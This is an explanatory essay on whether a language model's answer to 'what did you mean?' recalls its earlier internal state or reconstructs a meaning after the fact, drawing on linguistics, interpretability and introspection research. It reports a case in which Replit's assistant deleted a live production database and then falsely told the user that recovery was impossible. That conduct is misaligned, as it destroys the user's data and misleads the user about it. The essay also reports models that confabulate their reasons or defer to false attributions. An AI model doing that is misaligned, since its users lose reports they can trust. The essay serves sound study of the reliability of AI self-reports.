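# When a language model is asked what it meant by its own earlier vague wording

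## Vague words and the question "what did you mean?"

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text a small piece at a time. People ask chatbots for advice, and some of the advice is so vague that they have to ask what it meant. The chatbot nearly always answers. Its answer may describe something inside the model that helped produce the earlier words, or it may be an explanation that the model put together only after the question was asked.

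Suppose a developer has to migrate a company's customer records from an old database to a new one and asks a model whether the plan is sound. The model writes, "The migration should be mostly fine, but scale could be an issue." Some messages later, the developer asks what it meant by "scale", and the model immediately answers, "the number of users." That is a sensible meaning, but the amount of data would have been just as sensible.

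### Vague, ambiguous and hedged wording

"Mostly fine" is vague because it has no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry says that the usual sign of vagueness is the existence of borderline cases. The phrase clearly applies to a migration that loses nothing and clearly does not apply to one that destroys half the records. If one record in five hundred arrives with a garbled address, neither is clear, and counting the records more carefully would not settle it. The entry quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who attributed this uncertainty to the speaker rather than to the listener's ignorance, because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate".

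"Scale" is ambiguous because it has two or more distinct readings, here the number of users and the amount of data. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity by how far apart the readings are. The precise readings of a vague word lie close together, as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" do for "tall", while those of an ambiguous word usually lie far apart, like the two meanings of "bat". A strict linguist might object that "scale" has a single general meaning, size, and leaves open the size of what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) entry separates such general words from ambiguous ones; "aunt", for instance, covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without being ambiguous between them. But the same entry describes a diner who orders filet mignon, does not mention cooking it, and protests "that's not what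 I meant" when it arrives raw. A speaker can also have something definite in mind when using a general word, which is what matters for the developer's question.

Vague and ambiguous words allow different kinds of answer to "what did you mean?". Someone who has used an ambiguous word can say which of its ordinary senses they intended, so "the number of users" is at least the right sort of answer to a question about "scale". Intention can't make a vague word precise in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness points out, nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. If the developer had asked about "mostly fine" and the model had replied "fewer than 1 percent of the records will fail", the figure would have been more precise than anything the phrase meant. It might report an estimate the model already had when it used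 the phrase. Otherwise it is a new claim, and the developer should check it like any other.

"Could" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, traces the term to a 1972 article by the linguist George Lakoff, who was interested in words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy". Later linguists distinguished hedges that blur the content of a claim ("his feet were sort of blue") from those that weaken the speaker's commitment to it ("I think his feet were blue"). "Could" and "should" in the migration sentence weaken commitment. "Mostly" blurs content and appears in Lakoff's own list of hedges, which the language blog hellog (2021) reproduces, so "mostly fine" is hedged as well as vague. People also hedge to be polite, or to protect themselves in case they are wrong, so "could" is weak evidence of doubt even in a human speaker.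 What produces it in a model has to be measured.

### Settled and unsettled intentions

Unclear wording can arise in two quite different ways. Sometimes the speaker has a definite meaning but picks words that fail to show it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) analyses a documented case step by step, the runway collision at Tenerife on 27 March 1977, which killed 583 people. In fog, the captain of a departing aircraft radioed that they were now at takeoff. He meant that the aircraft had begun its takeoff roll, but the controller understood that it was holding at the takeoff position.

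In other cases the speaker has an unsettled intention, meaning they have not fixed on any one reading when speaking. Abbaschian, who draws on nine fields of research to sort misunderstandings into eleven mechanisms, calls this intent underspecification and illustrates it with an office exchange. A manager asks for someone to look into a client's account, Henderson, by Friday, and a colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this was not what was needed but cannot say what was. Over two further exchanges, the manager changes the request to a call to the client and then to a short summary for a meeting. Abbaschian's test is whether the speaker had a formed intention at the time of speaking. The repeated reformulations and the manager's inability to answer a direct question count as evidence that there was none. Better wording would not have helped, because the manager had not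 yet settled on what to ask for.

Abbaschian constructed the manager case because a real one would need evidence that the speaker's meaning was still open when they spoke, and observers can only infer that from what the speaker does later. The evidence that people speak before settling what they mean is indirect. In a survey of ten languages, the median gap between turns was at most 300 milliseconds, but planning even a one-word utterance takes at least 600. Speakers therefore start planning a reply before the other person has finished, and often commit to it before its content is complete. An analysis of 959 self-corrections found that speakers broke off to replace the message itself as well as to fix slips in wording. None of this research set out to explain misunderstanding, as Abbaschian says, but it suggests that unsettled intentions are an ordinary part of human talk.

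The difference can be written down. Abbaschian treats the forming of an intention as a probability distribution over possible meanings, given the speaker's goal, knowledge and situation. When the intention is settled, nearly all of the probability sits on one meaning. One possible measure of how unsettled it is is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If "users" has a probability of 99 percent and "data" 1 percent, the entropy is about 0.08 bits; at 50 percent each it is a full bit. Choosing the words is a separate step, with its own probabilities, and a word is ambiguous when more than one meaning could have led to it:

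p("scale" | users) > 0 and p("scale" | data) > 0

Both conditions hold whether the entropy was 0.08 bits or 1 bit. The developer sees only the word, and the word is the same.

Ambiguous wording is therefore a poor guide to the state of whatever produced it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) notes that a question put to a model may have several correct answers, depending on how one reads it, while a particular model can produce only one of them. In that study, the number of answers a model could produce varied substantially between models, and even the strongest model could produce far fewer than the average number of correct answers. The finding concerns text that a model reads, so it applies only by analogy to text that a model writes. Still, a developer may similarly see two readings of "scale" when the model's computation involved only one.

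Abbaschian's test is of little use on a chatbot. The manager's trouble came to light because the manager had no answer. The model answered immediately, and very likely would have done so whatever happened when it wrote the sentence. Its ready answer therefore doesn't establish that it had a settled intention, though an inability to answer would suggest that it did not.

### How a model produces a sentence

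A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. These numbers, called activations, make up the model's internal state. In a step called attention, the computation for one token also uses numbers already computed for earlier tokens, which is how the words "migration" and "database" can affect how the model processes "scale".

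After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software in effect always takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1 the draw follows the model's probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of whether Anthropic's models can report on their own internal states, used temperature 0 for the example conversations and temperature 1 for repeated trials.

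Suppose that after "mostly fine, but" the model gives "scale" a probability of 40 percent, "downtime" 25 percent and "performance" 15 percent. Another draw could have produced "downtime", and the developer would have asked about that word instead. The model doesn't have to choose between users and data before it produces "scale", because both readings can raise the probability of that token, but it could still have done so. If the developer had mentioned 40,000 subscribers earlier, the activations behind "scale" may well have had a lot to do with users.

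The model produces the later answer by the same procedure. The input is the whole transcript, including the model's earlier sentence and the developer's question, and attention may give the model access to some of what it computed when it wrote that sentence.

### Three accounts of one reply

The model may have recalled what it meant. If so, its activations represented the meaning "number of users" while it was writing "scale", and its later answer depends on that state. Lindsey calls this requirement grounding. A report is grounded if it would have changed accordingly had the internal state been different. A correct report can be ungrounded, as when a model accurately describes itself as a transformer, the design behind most language models, because it learned to say so in training and without inspecting its own workings.

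The model may instead have reconstructed a meaning from the transcript. It would have inferred the most likely reading from its own sentence and the remark about 40,000 subscribers, much as a colleague reading the same transcript might. A reconstruction can be right, but it is a confabulation if the model presents it as a memory when nothing connects it to the model's earlier state.

Alternatively, the model may have had no settled meaning to report. The activations behind "scale" may have favoured neither users nor data, or have concerned size in general, so that the word only got a definite reading when the model answered the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the strongest form of this view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine which meaning an ambiguous word has on a given occasion, and that language models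 lack intentions of the right kind. If they are right, there is no fact about which reading the model meant. A weaker form of the view requires only that this model had not settled on a meaning for "scale" in this sentence.

The last two accounts can both be true of a single reply. A model that hadn't settled on a meaning when it wrote the sentence can still infer one from the transcript. Its answer is then a reasonable guess at what a human would have meant by the sentence, but there is no earlier meaning of the model's own to check it against.

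Under all three accounts, the model gives the same answer, "the number of users", in the same confident tone. Follow-up questions do not help much. Asked whether it is sure, the model may add that it was thinking of peak traffic on Monday mornings, but that detail could have arisen in any of the same three ways. Lindsey argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. Training data contain many examples of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can learn to produce such descriptions whether or not it has examined anything. Even when the models in Lindsey's experiments correctly identified something in their internal state, they often added details that Lindsey could not verify. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal state or test whether the model knows anything about its words that an outsider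 with the same transcript does not.

### Acting on the answer

If the migration is risky because of the number of users, the developer should test the new database under heavy traffic and switch over at a quiet hour. If it is risky because of the amount of data, the developer should copy the records in batches, check the disk space and allow for a copy that takes longer than one night. Suppose the company has few users but twenty years of records. The developer reads "the number of users", sees that traffic is modest, and goes ahead without preparing for a large copy.

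Abbaschian defines a gap between intended and understood meaning as material when it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion. If the model had meant the amount of data and then reconstructed its own meaning wrongly, the gap here is plainly material. If it had not settled on a meaning, the developer has not misunderstood anything, but the answer still does harm by narrowing a warning that could cover two dangers to only one. The answer also stays in the transcript and influences everything the model writes next. If the developer asks for a checklist, the model will now probably list traffic tests and include little about disk space, and the developer may mistake the checklist's agreement with the earlier answer for confirmation.

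A baseless answer can sound confident. *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) recounts a case from the same year in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live production database. When the user, Jason Lemkin, asked about restoring the earlier state, the assistant wrongly told him that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The parallel is loose, because Lemkin asked what the system could do and not what a phrase had meant, but he too could not tell from the wording of the reply that it was wrong.

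Readers tend not to question an answer that expresses no doubt. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) observed that chatbots still encourage people to assume polished answers are correct, and an experiment that Abbaschian cites found that people ask for clarification less often when they know a machine produced the words. A developer who asks what the model meant by "scale" has already done more than many would. It would be safer still to ask instead whether the number of users or the amount of data is the greater threat to this migration, because the developer can check that answer against the database.

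## The view that a model can recall what it intended

People who explain chatbots to newcomers often warn that a chatbot remembers what it wrote but not how it came to write it. The warning has a real basis, since the transcript that the model receives with each new message contains the word "scale" but no record of the processing that produced it. On this account, a model asked to explain "scale" can only interpret its old sentence as another reader would, and its answer can match its earlier processing only by luck.

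vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, whose paper *Latent Introspection* (2026) tests whether a model can detect changes to its own internal state, call it a misconception that models have no lasting state between tokens. They argue that a model has a hidden state within a conversation, in addition to the text, and can draw on it later. If so, the model might be able to recall what it meant by "scale". The argument rests on how a model processes a token.

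### What a later token can use

nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers* compares each layer of a model to a block of memory with one cell for every token. At each layer, the model writes some numbers into the current token's cell and then reads from the cells of all the tokens so far. Engineers call these numbers keys and values. The keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the values carry the information that moves forward. The model computes both from its activations at that layer, so they contain the results of intermediate processing as well as the identity of the word.

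When a model with 60 layers writes its answer to the developer, layer 20 can read what it computed earlier for "migration", "but" and "scale", and layer 40 can do the same with its own earlier results. If the model had connected "scale" with the 40,000 subscribers by layer 40, it can use that connection in its answer without working it out again.

A layer cannot read what a higher layer computed for an earlier token, even though those results already exist. nostalgebraist explains that this restriction lets developers train a model on all the tokens of a text in parallel. It also limits recall, because an interpretation of "scale" that first formed at layer 55 becomes available to the answer only at layer 55, leaving just the last few layers to turn it into words. A model could therefore have meant something definite and still have difficulty reporting it.

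Software usually keeps the keys and values in memory during a conversation, in the KV cache. If the developer comes back a week later, the provider has probably cleared the cache, and the model has to reprocess the transcript from the beginning. This doesn't affect the argument, because the model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so the developer's later question cannot change what it computes at "scale". Given the same text, the same model produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences.

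Experiments by vgel and colleagues support this view. They altered a model's activations only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, removed the alteration, and then asked the model about it. The probabilities of the model's answers shifted, although the words of the first turn had not changed. The alteration could have reached the answers only through the keys and values.

Whether the model is recalling the intention behind a word depends on which token's computation it draws on. The probabilities that led to "scale" came from the computation at the token before it, "but". The computation at "scale" happened after the software had picked that word, and was used to predict the next one, "could". A later answer can draw on both. Suppose the activations at "but" represented only a general worry about the migration, and "users" first appeared in them at "scale". The model would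 then have settled on a meaning by reading its own word. If it later answered "the number of users", it would be reporting a real earlier state, but not an intention that produced the word.

The stored state doesn't record who wrote the sentence either. If someone else had typed the migration sentence into the model's turn as a prefill, the model would compute the same keys and values for it. The only clue to who wrote it is whether the activations before each word made that word likely, and Lindsey's experiments with inserted words use this clue.

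### What leaves no trace

The last layer stores keys and values computed from the activations that enter it. Anything it computes after that affects only the probabilities for the next token, and later tokens can't read it. The model doesn't store the probabilities either. It may be able to estimate them roughly, because much of what they were based on is still available, but it can't look them up. The random draw that picks the token happens outside the model.

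Suppose that when the model reached "The migration should be", it gave "mostly" a probability of 0.45, "largely" 0.30 and "probably" 0.25. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.45 produces "mostly", one from 0.45 to 0.75 produces "largely", and anything higher produces "probably". Suppose the number was 0.31, which produced "mostly". If it had been 0.62, the developer would have read "largely fine", even though every activation up to that point would have been the same.

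So there is a reason inside the model why "mostly" was the likeliest word, but no internal reason why it won that draw. In 55 out of 100 draws it would have lost. If the developer asks why the model wrote "mostly" and not "largely", a true answer has to mention chance. An answer that appeals only to some fine difference in meaning between the two words is an invention. (None of this applies at temperature 0.)

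The draw can also affect what the developer learns. "Mostly" and "largely" suggest that part of the migration may go wrong, whereas "probably" suggests that all of it may. The model's state before the draw favoured the milder warning over the more serious one by three to one. If the model later explains that by "mostly fine" it meant a few records might fail, it may be reporting part of that state correctly and leaving out the rest.

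The recall view is more plausible for the question about "scale". A single state can raise the probability of several words. If the activations represented the amount of data, then "scale", "volume" and "size" may all have been likely. In that case, the meaning would have been present before random sampling picked the word.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they give the visible answer. If that reasoning mentioned that twenty years of records would take a long time to copy, a model that can still read that reasoning doesn't need to recover anything from its activations. Whether the earlier reasoning is still available to it depends on the provider, the model and the settings.

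According to *Thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep it only until the user sends another message, then process the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there". OpenAI returns reasoning to developers in encrypted form by default, and some of its models have a setting that restores the reasoning from all earlier turns. An older OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, included a diagram in which the model lost the reasoning from previous turns.

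A model reproduces its earlier activations only if it processes the same text, including any reasoning it wrote before its answer. When Haiku 4.5 reasons first and then writes "scale", its activations at that word depend on the reasoning. By the next message the reasoning has been dropped, so the model can't reproduce those activations. It computes different ones from the same sentence, and they may favour a different meaning.

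The developer cannot easily check the answer against the reasoning. Anthropic provides only a summary of that reasoning, written by a different model, and its newest models return no reasoning text unless the application asks for the summary. Anthropic also warns that several models, including Fable 5.2, may refuse requests that try to get their internal reasoning into the reply. A plain question about what "scale" meant probably wouldn't count as such a request.

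### Cut and pasted conversations

A model doesn't always receive the whole of a long conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that chat interfaces can drop the oldest messages first, and that compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. If the software drops the message about the 40,000 subscribers, the model works out the meaning of "scale" again without it. If compaction has reduced the whole exchange to a line about migration risks, the model has only that line to work from.

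The model that answers may not be the one that wrote the sentence, because an application can switch models partway through a conversation, for instance when the first model refuses a request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so Anthropic's system leaves that reasoning out when Opus answers. If the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, that model can read its own reasoning again. On recent Claude models, changing an earlier message also invalidates the reasoning that came after it, and the system either rejects the request or drops the reasoning.

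Suppose the developer pastes the transcript into a model from another company and asks what "scale" meant. The second model computes its own activations from the text and has no access to the first model's. It will very likely answer anyway, perhaps with "the number of users", but it can only reconstruct the meaning from the text. The case is less clear if the developer pastes the transcript into a new chat with the original model. The words are the same, but they are now part of the developer's message and follow different text, so the activations will differ somewhat from the originals.

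### Words that a model represents in advance

For the recall view to hold, the earlier state must also have contained something like an intention. The best evidence that it sometimes does comes from research on rhyme. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its activations already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model often ended the line with another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words in that line changed too, which suggests that the model was choosing words to lead up to the rhyme. The researchers could also make the model end the line with "green", which didn't rhyme, by injecting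 a representation of that word. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends this work.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference:

push = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

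They then added this push to the activations at one token near the end of a first line. After a line ending in "brick", one model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the push, it tended towards "enduring sun and rain". Pushing at the last word of the first line produced the target rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed, except in the models that were worst at rhyming. In answers to questions, a similar push towards a noun beginning with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common before the noun appeared. The "an" in "could be an issue" may likewise show that the model already represented "issue" or another noun beginning with a vowel, but it doesn't show whether the issue was users or data.

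Researchers disagree about how widely models plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information present in a model's state from information the model uses. They trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the classifiers did well in the largest model of each of the three families tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared 63 percent of the time at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it hardly ever appeared, and the models continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

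This makes some of Maar and colleagues' results less striking. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may change the sound the model matches without touching any plan. The results for "a" and "an" are harder to explain this way, because the model has to work out the noun itself. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which one representation must help cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. With couplets, even large models seldom plan far ahead.

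Advice about a database doesn't rhyme, so a model writing it has no rhyme word to plan for. When Ma and Rui tried to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text, their classifiers did no better than guesses based on how common each word was. This is evidence against the idea that models usually have their exact words ready in advance. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because a model could represent the idea that copying will take too long before choosing any of the words for it. The planning experiments tested whether models represent upcoming words, not whether a model had settled on one sense of a word like "scale".

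A model may also represent more than it writes. *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that small models retained information about correct continuations they had not produced. How far ahead their internal states encoded upcoming text depended on the task. If large models do the same, the model's state when it wrote "scale" could have included both users and data, and a faithful report would mention both.

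### From a plan to a report

These experiments show that a model's later report could describe a real plan, but not that the report depends on that plan. A model that ended a line with "rabbit" can say it wanted a rhyme for "grab it", but anyone who reads the couplet could give the same explanation. To show that the report depends on the plan, researchers would have to change the plan, keep the text the same, and see whether the report changed.

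*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to connecting the two. For each word in a model's vocabulary, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations that, averaged over many contexts, made the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. These patterns were involved in planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

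The same kind of pattern affected what the model reported. The researchers told it that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the pattern for a concept such as "lightning" while it processed the user's message. They also wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have detected something. In most trials the model then named the right concept, and with "lightning" the word appeared nowhere else in the reply. So a model can later report something that was present only in the activations of earlier tokens. This is the planning work's best support for the recall view, but the researchers supplied both the thought and the cue to report it, whereas the developer is asking about a word that the model produced by itself.

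### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Each sets a different requirement for the answer "the number of users".

The answer is accurate only if the model's activations represented the number of users when it wrote "scale". If they represented the amount of data, the answer is wrong, even if it fits the conversation well. If they favoured neither reading, the accurate answer is that the model hadn't settled on one.

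If the answer is also grounded, it would change to "the amount of data" when researchers changed the activations behind "scale" to represent data instead of users, without editing the transcript.

Internality rules out descriptions that the model could have inferred from its own output. In Lindsey's example, a model notices odd replies in its earlier turns and concludes that someone has jailbroken it (got it to ignore its safety training). The remark about 40,000 subscribers causes a similar problem in the migration conversation, even though the developer wrote it. Any reader could infer "users" from the remark, so a correct answer there is weak evidence of recall. The evidence would be much stronger if the text pointed to users, the activations pointed to data, and the model answered "data". An answer based on the model's written reasoning also fails this condition, since the reasoning is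 output. The developer may not mind, because reasoning written before the sentence could be a good guide to what the sentence meant.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest condition to test. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because the stimulation made that word more likely. In the same way, a model might begin "I meant the number of" and finish with "users" because some activity related to users was left over from earlier. That answer could be accurate and grounded, and the developer could safely act on it. But it would not meet Lindsey's condition, because the model would not have represented the fact that it had meant users before producing the word.

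Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not demonstrate such representations directly. They test for indirect signs, using questions that cannot be answered from leftover activity without a further step. For "scale", such a question might be "Did you have one particular meaning in mind?" Leftover activity related to users makes the word "users" more likely, but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more likely. A model could still answer "yes" because it has learned from human conversation that people usually do. Its "yes" would count as evidence only if it also answered "no" when its activations had favoured neither reading.

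## The view that the answer is a reconstruction

A model that has learned how people talk about their intentions can answer "what did you mean?" without using anything it computed earlier. On the reconstruction view, a model normally answers this way, by producing the most likely explanation of its sentence, even though the keys and values from the original processing may still be available.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes the general claim that a model built to produce probable text will produce explanations that are coherent and fit the context, whether or not they match the causes they describe. The paper compares this to confabulation in patients with certain brain injuries, who explain their own behaviour fluently and sincerely but wrongly. Healthy people do something similar, and much of the support for the view comes from experiments on them.

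### People who cite the wrong causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

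Another of their experiments is closer to the developer's question, because it concerned why people had said a particular word. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Those who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the target word, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that these had probably had an effect. But the number who agreed bore little relation to the number whose answers the pairs had changed.

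Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it. For example, a stocking's weave sounds like a more plausible reason for preferring it than its place on a table. If that is right, people who only hear about the situation should give the same answers as those who were in it.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction. They had women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor, and varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed these influences from one-line descriptions. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

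| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real influences |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers correctly identified what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but had little idea what had influenced their other ratings. The observers did about as well as the readers on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. By that standard, a model's correct answer that it meant "the number of users" is not evidence of self-awareness if a colleague with the transcript would have said the same.

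Psychologists disputed these conclusions. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review of earlier research selective and objected to the comparison with observers. Two people can reach the same answer by different routes, so agreement between readers and observers does not show that the readers lacked access to their own reasons. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant data and found signs that the readers had some access to them.

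### Defending a choice one did not make

The people in these studies were explaining things they had really done, whereas participants in choice blindness experiments explain a choice the experimenter has falsely attributed to them. These experiments are the closest human parallel to the developer's question, because the developer also attributes a sentence to the model and asks the model to explain it.

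In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13 percent, and at most 26 percent when their comments in later interviews were counted. They were no better at noticing a switch when the two faces looked very different.

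Participants' explanations for the switched faces were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had chosen. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would have noticed such a switch. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

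A few participants in the face experiment gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. For example, they said they had chosen a woman because she smiled, while holding the picture of a different woman, who looked solemn. Their reports therefore included some information about the real choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes a middle position on such evidence, which is that people may combine real information from their own thinking with inference, without having access to the process that led to the decision. A model's answer about "scale" could be a similar mixture.

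Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on both people and models. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and on 200 occasions the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They missed 91 percent of the switches. Wu then had fifteen models make similar comparisons, thanked each one for preferring the answer it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 chose the second answer, saying that this answer tried to steer the discussion towards a solution. When told that it had preferred the first, the model agreed and criticised the second for introducing a confusing tangent.

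Most of the models did better than that. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in between 4 and 33 percent. But the models, unlike the human participants, could reread what they had chosen. When Wu limited the first reply to a letter with no reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. These models had apparently relied on their written reasons to catch the mistake. Six models almost never accepted the false attribution in either version, but that may only mean they read the transcript more carefully.

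Deference explains part of this. When Wu attributed the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, half of the thirteen models in the clean comparison abandoned the choice in more than 91 percent of trials. A model that accepts a false account of its choice may therefore be deferring to the user rather than misreading itself. Either way, the reasons it gives for the choice cannot come from a memory of making it.

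However, models read their own words somewhat differently from how an outsider would. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran et al., 2025) reports experiments in which a model tended to stick to an earlier answer that it could see in the prompt. The tendency almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. So a model may defend "the number of users" more firmly because the transcript labels the migration sentence as its own. This bias in how the model reads does not require any memory of writing the sentence.

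### Sarkar's argument

The human evidence shows that fluent explanations can come from somewhere other than memory. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that in language models they always do. When someone asks a model to explain an earlier output, the model runs again and generates the explanation token by token. A genuine explanation would have to draw on facts about how the model produced the output, such as the activations or training data involved. If the model cannot access those facts while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the output and the explanation in a single message does not help, because the explanation is still more output.

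Sarkar calls these statements "exoplanations", since they come from outside the process they seem to describe. Sarkar considers even "rationalisation" too generous, because the word suggests that the model has reflected on what it did.

The weak point in Sarkar's argument is its "if" condition. A model cannot look up its training data, but attention does let it read part of what it computed for earlier tokens. For activations, then, Sarkar's conclusion that models cannot explain themselves goes further than the argument supports. The argument does establish that the way a model produces an explanation doesn't guarantee that the explanation uses this information.

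*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that a model's explanation of an earlier choice does not by itself show that the reason it gives existed in the model's earlier state. The question adds new tokens to the conversation, so the model answers from a new state. It may have produced the reason only after the choice had become part of the transcript. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for overlooking this possibility.

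There is also evidence that models, like the stocking shoppers, leave real causes out of their explanations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models followed this pattern in their own answers, but when they explained those answers, they generally gave other reasons and did not mention the position.

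### A poem and a temperature setting

Some self-descriptions may still count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a test in which the description must be accurate and a causal process must link the internal state it describes to the description. They apply the test to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

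In the first case, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, including brainstorming the key features of elephants, picturing them on the savanna and choosing a simple rhyme scheme. It finished by claiming to have "read the poem aloud several times", which is plainly false. Some of the other steps might loosely correspond to something in the model. For instance, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could refer to activations that represent those characteristics. Comșa and Shanahan nevertheless rejected the account, arguing that the model was by far most likely imitating how human writers describe their work, with no relevant causal link to its own processing.

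The second example concerned temperature, a setting that a model cannot access directly. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", noted that this was simple and factual, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The model was not always right, but when it was, the causal chain was clear. The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from the style to its answer. Comșa and Shanahan accepted this as a minimal case of introspection.

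But the chain runs through text that anyone can read. A person who saw the two sentences could have guessed the settings just as well. Song and colleagues later tested this objection by experiment. The temperature report would also fail Lindsey's internality condition, which excludes anything a model could infer from its own output. The report is better described as a good reconstruction, because the model cited its evidence and that evidence did depend on the setting.

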